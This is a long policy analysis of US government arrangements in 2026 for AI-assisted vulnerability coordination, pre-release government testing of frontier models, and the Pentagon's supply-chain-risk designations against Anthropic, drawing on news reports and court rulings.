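Section 2 of the order is about defending networks. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow, to speed up the defense of their systems. CISA also had to help states and small infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get better security tools. These could include "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the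 NSA sets. (In section 3, Trump asked for a voluntary system that would give the government early access to such models.)

Treasury got the job of forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with Cairncross, the NSA and CISA. Companies would take part voluntarily. Axios described an earlier draft of the plan as a shift away from CISA's central role in finding exploitable flaws and warning about them.

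CISA therefore kept a lot of work, including some of the hardest. A large bank can run an AI security tool itself, but a rural hospital may need someone to explain the results and install the fixes. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, insisted CISA was ready to play a leading role.

The order provided no new money. It is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies have to pay for the work from funds Congress has already given them or may give them later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. Moving the lead to Treasury partly protects the work from immigration disputes like the one that cut off DHS's funding in February, but not from a general government shutdown.

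### One flaw's path through Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline in the order. However, The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as already operating. The program is based in Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA.

Suppose an AI lab's model finds a flaw in a free program that hundreds of water utilities use to control their pumps remotely. From what officials have described, the flaw would follow roughly this path:

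1. Before scanning the program, the lab checks with the clearinghouse that nobody else is already doing so. Officials call this "deconflicting", and it saves companies from paying for the same search twice.
2. The lab reports the flaw through VINCE, an existing online platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs with CISA's sponsorship. There the lab, the program's developers and outside coordinators can discuss the flaw in private.
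3. Engineers confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it, because AI models also report flaws that turn out to be harmless or nonexistent.
4. A team from government and industry ranks the flaw against others. One that lets a stranger stop a city's pumps would come before one that crashes a rarely used menu.
5. The team helps the program's developers write and test a patch. An AI model may produce the first draft.
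6. Gold Eagle tells agencies and companies that the patch exists and how urgently they need it.

The utilities then have to install the patch. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. CISA could order civilian federal agencies to install the patch, but not a water company.

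The last step is also dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. A small utility may need weeks to test a patch on equipment it can't easily switch off. Better coordination before the release does not shorten that time, but clear advice on which patches matter most might.

### Members and results

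The White House declined to name the companies involved. It described them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies", according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN story published in Egypt Independent. Claims Journal reported that Cairncross said the program included developers of open-source AI models, but he didn't name them either. SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

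At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but there is still no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received or the patches it has helped distribute.

Anthropic has published more about its own program. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. That figure doesn't measure repairs, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models find. Gold Eagle is meant to address this bottleneck, so the number of completed repairs would be the best measure of its success.

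### The experts' doubts

Several experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the government was promising too much, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, argued that the government should restaff CISA instead. The article, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), also described problems with funding and leadership.

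Stamos has a point. The government already ran or paid for several systems for handling security flaws, including the CVE program, which gives each publicly known flaw an identification number, and the National Vulnerability Database. At launch, officials had not explained how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programs. Treasury knows banks well but has much less experience with the volunteers who maintain free software.

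It is also unclear whether anyone has time to make the repairs. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described growing workloads at every stage, from checking reports to fixing the software. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* warned that most organizations, including the government, still lack the basic processes for handling reports of flaws. Luta advises organizations on such processes, so it could benefit from this view, but Anthropic's account of the bottleneck supports the warning.

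Officials have responded that the purpose of the program is to rank flaws. The senior White House official who briefed reporters stressed that government and industry engineers would work on the fixes together. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization". Ranking is a sensible way to handle the large number of reports, because many flaws pose little risk, but it does less to address the shortage of people, since somebody still has to repair the highest-ranked flaws.

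Companies may also hesitate to report. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the federal immigration services agency, said participation could be one of the program's biggest challenges. Officials had given little detail about how they would protect companies that share information.

The 2015 sharing law may not fill this gap even if Congress renews it. Its protection from lawsuits generally depends on reporting through CISA's channels, and a report to a Treasury program might not qualify.

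In October, some governments and companies took their websites offline to patch serious, decades-old flaws that AI had uncovered in PHP, a programming language behind millions of sites. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) on November 17, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds cited the episode as a reason for a national effort to find and fix flaws with AI. They wrote that "a coordinated national strategy" was missing.

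Cantwell and Rounds never mentioned Gold Eagle, although they asked for something very similar four months after its launch. They may have left it out for political or tactical reasons, and the program may have helped with PHP privately. Still, both senators follow cybersecurity closely, and they evidently did not think Gold Eagle had solved the problem.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the AI task force, named the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists consumers and religious organizations among the groups the task force would consult.

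Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. None of them runs an agency whose main job is defending civilian networks.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The leaders also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

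They did warn AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). CISA had already asked labs to report many of the same incidents in its January 2025 AI playbook, but without any threat.

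CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Cantwell and Rounds urged the task force to bring in CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

CISA may have a larger role than is publicly visible. It works with Cairncross's office and still has duties under the June order. But a role that infrastructure operators can't see doesn't help them know whom to call.

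### Cairncross's case for working with industry

Cairncross will run a working group with Clayton on a pledge that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. He has argued for working closely with companies since his Senate confirmation in 2025, when he wrote that government and industry need "robust information exchange to illuminate the battlefield". He promised to look for barriers to such exchange and to build trusted partnerships.

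The argument is strong for software flaws. Companies write most of the software, own most of the infrastructure and now build the models that find the flaws. The government can see foreign hackers preparing to use a flaw, which may be the best reason to rank it first. Neither side can rank flaws well without the other, and Gold Eagle is an attempt to combine what they know.

Carrying it out is harder because Cairncross has a small staff and, by his own account, no technical background in cybersecurity. Horizon noted in June that several of his office's AI specialists had recently left. Politico, cited by Frazier, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for action on AI partly because he worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly. An office with so few people can't exchange much information with industry, so Cairncross needs agencies like CISA and Treasury to do most of the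 work.

### Did the help become more reliable?

The shift has probably made it easier for the leading labs to get the government's attention. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and the NSA was using the model within two weeks. A lab that finds a dangerous flaw in banking software can expect senior officials to take it seriously.

This attention is less certain to last. Horizon pointed out that Treasury had very limited involvement in AI policy six months before the June order and that the leading agencies could change again within another six months. Treasury's new role owes a lot to Bessent's personal interest. A successor with other priorities could leave Gold Eagle in place but with few engineers, especially if it never gets its own budget.

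The quality of the help depends on the agency. The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff, and it had months of practice with Mythos before CISA had any. Treasury has experience protecting banks, but little is public about which of its offices does the AI work. CISA still has relevant expertise, and on July 15 it joined the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing guidance on disclosing software flaws, according to Inside Privacy.

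The new arrangements also do a different job from the old ones. Gold Eagle may remove a flaw that hackers would have used against an AI lab, but its published tasks don't include warning a lab about an intruder, analyzing unfamiliar malware or getting five rival companies on a call, as the JCDC could. Michael's system is for labs to warn the government. A lab that discovered a break-in would still have to turn to the FBI, the NSA or CISA's remaining staff.

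Federal cyber help has mostly shifted away from CISA. Coordination on software flaws may have improved, but no results yet show it. Small operators could be worse off, because they still depend on CISA while political attention has moved elsewhere. The argument for the shift is that an urgent problem could not wait for CISA to rebuild. That is a fair point, but CISA needed rebuilding largely because of the administration's own cuts.

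### When the helper is an intelligence or military agency

An intelligence agency has advantages in protecting a lab from foreign spies. The NSA may know which hackers are interested in the lab and how they usually get in, and it is used to protecting secrets as valuable as model weights.

But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and an unpatched flaw can help it do that. Models like Mythos can speed up both hacking of this kind and defense. According to Small Wars Journal, it is unconfirmed whether the NSA has used Mythos for offensive missions.

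This matters for Gold Eagle because the NSA advises the clearinghouse. The June order requires confidentiality and limits on use for models that labs show the government before release. It contains no such terms for flaws that companies report to Gold Eagle, and the White House's announcement doesn't promise that the NSA won't exploit those flaws before a patch is ready.

There is no evidence that this has happened. AI also makes keeping a flaw secret less attractive, because a rival may use its own model to find the same flaw within days. The NSA would lose little by adopting a written rule against exploiting reported flaws, and the rule might persuade more companies to report them.

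Going through a civilian agency would not remove the problem entirely, because CISA has to pass threat data on to the Defense Department. But a company that deals directly with the NSA loses a civilian intermediary whose staff can explain what the government wants and have no use for the flaw themselves.

The larger difference is that the Pentagon buys the labs' models, wants a say in how they may be used, and can cut a company off from military work. In spring 2026, Anthropic was giving the NSA access to Mythos while fighting the Pentagon in court. Some foreign customers might also trust a lab less if they knew an American spy agency had helped secure its data centers.

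The task force raises a similar concern because one of its leaders, Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over poor data security. A lab that reports a breach to Michael's system may wonder whether the FTC's lawyers will see the report.

These risks are much smaller when a lab reports a flaw in someone else's software than when it reports a break-in to its own systems. Reporting the flaw reveals little about the lab and may also protect the lab's systems. A cautious lab could therefore send Gold Eagle every flaw its models find and still call a lawyer before telling the same agencies about a break-in.

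## Government access to frontier models before release

In the June order that led to Gold Eagle, Trump also invited AI labs to let the government test their most capable models before other organizations can use them, a more sensitive request than asking for reports of software flaws. The White House finished the detailed rules in August 2026 but has not published them. A lab can legally refuse, though critics argue that refusing has become too risky for the arrangement to count as voluntary. In exchange, officials have publicly promised the labs little help with their own security.

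### Section 3 of the order

The invitation is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work out a system with other agencies. According to the Federal Register text, they had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

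The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a lab do the following:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the lab plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

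Government access is subject to conditions that protect the lab. These must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider theft, how officials may use the model, and what they may disclose. Trump left the details to the framework.

The 30 days in the order end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If the partners then test the model for another month, officials could have it two months before the public.

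Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but they keep their powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not rely on it alone to sue over a breach of confidentiality.

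### From draft to unpublished framework

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already arranging tests of unreleased models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic were taking part, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

White House officials were meanwhile briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a broader system. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, notes that an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days of early access.

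By late June Meta still had no testing agreement, though it had released a new model, Muse Spark, in April. Its rivals had already accepted such an arrangement, The Next Web (2026) pointed out. A Meta spokesman said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, Quartz (2026) reported. The public attention probably put more pressure on Meta to sign.

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early July officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models in the United States and abroad. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline.

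Trump had ordered that the hacking tests be classified, but not the framework. The same official told Axios that the public would still not see the framework, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Semafor reported that officials had also told companies they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

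### Known terms and participants

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed on the White House's August 4 meetings with companies. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

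Under one reported term, "employees" would have limited access to the model during the 30 days, but the account does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean the lab's own staff. If so, engineers might have to stop using their best model for a month. If it means government staff, the term protects the lab against leaks.

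The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. This exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some American developers of open models are unhappy with this exclusion and told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models.

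There is no public list of companies that have joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Microsoft also attended. It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. News coverage tends to confuse the framework with two other arrangements.

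| Arrangement | Known participants | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; Meta hoped in June to sign | Tests of models for national security risks |
| Framework under section 3 | No official list; companies at the August 4 meeting reportedly agreed | Up to 30 days of government access to covered frontier models |
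| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Independent audits and internal controls |

AI chief executives signed the September commitment, which is public, at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. A company's signature does not show that it gives the government early access to its models.

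### The releases it has affected

The government began influencing releases before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials reportedly approved customers one by one during the preview (The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

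OpenAI complied on June 26 but objected to the method. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. The company called the limited launch a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

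The clearest case since August is Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the process voluntary but said "we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

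*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but give its strongest hacking tools only to a small group of testers. It is unclear whether the government had any part in that limit. OpenAI's own safety rules required stronger safeguards for a model with Astra's rating, so it might have set the same limit without a government review. Later that month, the company held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

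### The argument that it is licensing

Critics from both left and right think the administration has created a licensing system for AI, in which a company cannot sell a product until the government approves it. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar complaint to Semafor in August.

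Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gave the fullest version of the argument that month in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He returned to it in Lawfare in October. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps amount to one.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Conner sees this episode as an implicit threat against every future model.

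The threat of controls is credible because the government has already imposed them once. But Anthropic was working with the government on pre-release testing at the time, so the controls can't have been a penalty for refusing all testing. This suggests that a lab can lose its product even if it cooperates. Declining a review may still add to the risk, since officials have more reason to fear a model they haven't seen.

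Conner also claims that labs now act as if they needed permission. OpenAI changed its GPT-5.6 launch two weeks after the Anthropic controls and waited for clearance before going further. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but OpenAI may also have wanted to keep good relations with a large customer or believed that the security concerns were sound. GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was finished, so its launch is better evidence of the administration's informal power than of the effect of the rules that officials later wrote.

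The government can also delay its approval of a wide launch, object to an early customer, or leave a lab unsure whether its model is covered. No law requires a lab to get these approvals, but a delay of a few weeks can be expensive if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

Secrecy concerns Conner because outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested. It could also demand changes to what a model says as a condition of approval. Conner offers no evidence that any of these hypothetical abuses has happened. If the criteria were public, though, a lab could at least ask why it had waited longer than a rival.

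Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret. A lab that knew the exact questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn what the NSA looks for. That doesn't explain why officials are hiding the rules on confidentiality or the choice of partners. Semafor reported concerns that companies left out of the briefing might decline a review because they knew too little about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

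Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He therefore objects mainly to a power without written limits, and a published framework with an appeals process would address much of that objection.

### The case that it is voluntary

The administration says that labs take part voluntarily. A White House official told reporters in June that the government was collaborating with labs on "shared approaches". The order supports this account because it sets no penalty for refusing a review and limits access to 30 days.

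The law also makes a formal license hard to create. The administration would need authority from Congress, and the order doesn't cite any, according to Just Security. Courts would quickly block a permit system without that authority. But Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market without a permit system. A lab could challenge export controls in court, but its product might be unavailable during the case.

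Some labs also want more government involvement than they have now. OpenAI responded to the June order by calling for a mandatory evaluation system because "the world needs more than voluntary commitments" (quoted in Haug Partners, *AI Regulation in Development?*). A company that asks for mandatory tests may be willing to take part in voluntary ones. Labs sometimes delay models without any government request, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

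The arrangement is voluntary in law, but for the leading labs it probably comes close to a binding partnership, because the June controls made the threat of a penalty credible. The best evidence against this would be a leading lab that declined a review, launched its model and suffered no consequences, but there has been no public case of this since August. Smaller labs have less to fear, because many of their models are likely to fall outside the framework and nobody has publicly pressed them to join.

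### What the labs get in return

A lab that takes part can find out before launch whether the NSA considers its model dangerous, and it has a say in which partners get the model early. If officials share their test results, the lab may learn about abilities its own staff missed. A completed review might also make a sudden ban less likely, though no official has promised that.

Giving the government early access to a model does not help the lab keep out spies. Trump declared a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries in section 1 of the order, but section 3 contains no promise to share threat intelligence, warn a lab about an intruder, or help after a break-in. Its cybersecurity conditions apply to the government's access to the model, so they protect the lab mainly against a risk that the review creates. The June memorandum NSPM-11 mentions threat intelligence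 only as an optional part of separate partnerships.

The unpublished framework could contain a stronger promise, but the accounts of the August meetings don't mention one, and companies would have had little reason to hide such a benefit. OpenAI wanted such an exchange. In April its head of national security policy said the company hoped to build channels with government for sharing threat intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

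As far as the public record shows, the labs give the government access to their models, and the government decides whether to share test results in return. Informal help may still follow, because NSA staff who spend a month with a model will get to know the lab's security team and may be quicker to call if they see a foreign service preparing an attack. Such a warning would be valuable, but a lab can't count on it when planning its defenses.

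### A model that crosses the threshold a month before launch

Suppose an AI lab plans to release a closed-source model to the public on March 3, 2027, and to give several banks and hospitals access on February 17. On February 1, its own tests show that the model can break into well-protected systems without human help. The lab can't see the NSA's threshold, but it suspects the model exceeds it.

| Decision | Can the lab refuse? | Likely cost of refusing |
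|---|---|---|
| Ask the NSA whether the model is covered | Yes | The lab launches without knowing how officials will react |
| Give the government access for 30 days | Yes, or it can offer less time | Suspicion from officials and bad publicity |
| Limit its own staff's use of the model during the review | Unclear, because the terms are unpublished | Possibly a dispute over the review |
| Accept the early partners that officials prefer | Yes, on paper | A longer negotiation and perhaps a later launch |
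| Delay or limit the public launch at officials' request | Yes | Possible export controls at very short notice |
| Obey an export control order | No, though it can sue | Legal penalties |

Asking the NSA whether a model is covered costs the lab little money, but it makes the next refusal harder. Once officials have declared the model covered, the lab can no longer claim that it didn't know. If the lab doesn't ask, officials may learn about the model's abilities from a customer or a news report after launch, when the lab has less time to reassure them.

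A full 30-day review starting on February 1 would end on March 3, the planned launch date. If the banks and hospitals still got their two weeks, the public launch would move to March 17. The lab could offer 16 days instead and keep its schedule, because the order allows "up to" 30. Officials might accept that if the lab had let them test earlier versions. A lab that had never dealt with them would probably have to choose between a shorter review that leaves officials uneasy and a later launch.

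The choice of partners could cause more trouble than the review. Officials might, for example, want to add a defense contractor and remove a hospital group with foreign owners. The order calls for the lab and officials to "collaborate" but gives neither the final say. The lab could insist on its own list, as Altman evidently would have liked to do with GPT-5.6, but the same officials would be deciding at the time whether they were comfortable with a wide release.

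If officials then ask the lab to postpone its March 3 launch until April, the lab can still legally go ahead. Few chief executives would do so after seeing Anthropic lose two models in 90 minutes. The lab can estimate what a month's delay would cost, but a shutdown after launch would cut off paying customers for an unknown time. The lab could avoid the framework by publishing the model's weights, but it could then never withdraw the model, and foreign states would get the weights it had been trying to protect.

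Suppose that on February 10, during the review, the NSA learns that foreign hackers have stolen a password from one of the lab's engineers. The agency has good reason to warn the lab, since the agency now has a stake in the model's safety. But section 3 does not require a warning, and the lab did not gain a right to one by granting access.

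## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of the consequences a lab can face for refusing the government comes from a dispute over a military contract rather than a pre-release review. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

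The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the military may do with a product it buys, and neither side was bargaining over cyber assistance. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, before the CISA cuts, so their relationship with Anthropic did not arise from unreliable federal cyber assistance. The case shows how much pressure officials can put on a lab that has federal customers.

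### The terms in dispute

The Pentagon and Anthropic worked closely before their relationship broke down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

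The military used Claude Gov, a special version with looser rules than commercial customers had. The military could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model could select and attack a target by itself. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the military's prompts.

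In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to criticize the government and decline its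 business, but that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

### From an ultimatum to two designations

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

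Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and a lab has less bargaining power when a rival is ready to take the contract.

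The formal designations followed on March 3. They rest on different laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk.

| | Older defense law (section 3252) | 2018 procurement law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
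| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Does the company get a hearing first? | The law doesn't require one | Yes, unless the matter is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | A federal trial court, in this case in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result so far | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

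### What the label does to a business

Neither law makes it illegal for a private company to use Claude. The 2018 law lets an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Justice Department read the older law even more narrowly. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court, among other things, that military contractors could still use Claude for civilian work and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no law authorized it.

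Contractors may still cut their use of Anthropic's products more than they have to. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider eliminating the products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that makes most of its money from the Pentagon would spend less on switching to another model than on arguing about the designation's scope.

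More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Most of the loss would come from other customers.

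The estimate comes from Anthropic, which was suing for relief, and the worst outcome did not happen. On March 26, four weeks after the announcements, a judge blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force because the appeals court declined to suspend it in April. The court called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, which suggests the surviving designation alone did not cripple the company.

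### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the government's statements. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the ban. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, described the risk as growing when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

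The timing also counted against the government. Officials had never recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and they announced the punishment the day after Amodei's statement. On March 4, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm and the measures went well beyond what a contract dispute could explain. For example, a housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, which the need for reliable weapons doesn't explain.

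Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, including any real discussion of milder measures. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

The Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding of risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

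Media reports in the court record linked the dispute to the January capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An Anthropic executive had reportedly raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

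The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also rejected the complaint about the lack of a hearing. Anthropic received a letter on March 4 but, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), did not get the formal determination until March 19. The judges thought the later chance to respond was enough, since Hegseth had considered the company's objections and rejected them in June.

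The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition. But the two courts disagree about motive. Lin's argument that the government was retaliating is strongest for the public bans, which covered agencies and companies with no role in fighting wars. A refused contract term is a more plausible reason for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems, though it does not explain why the Pentagon needed a national security label to do so.

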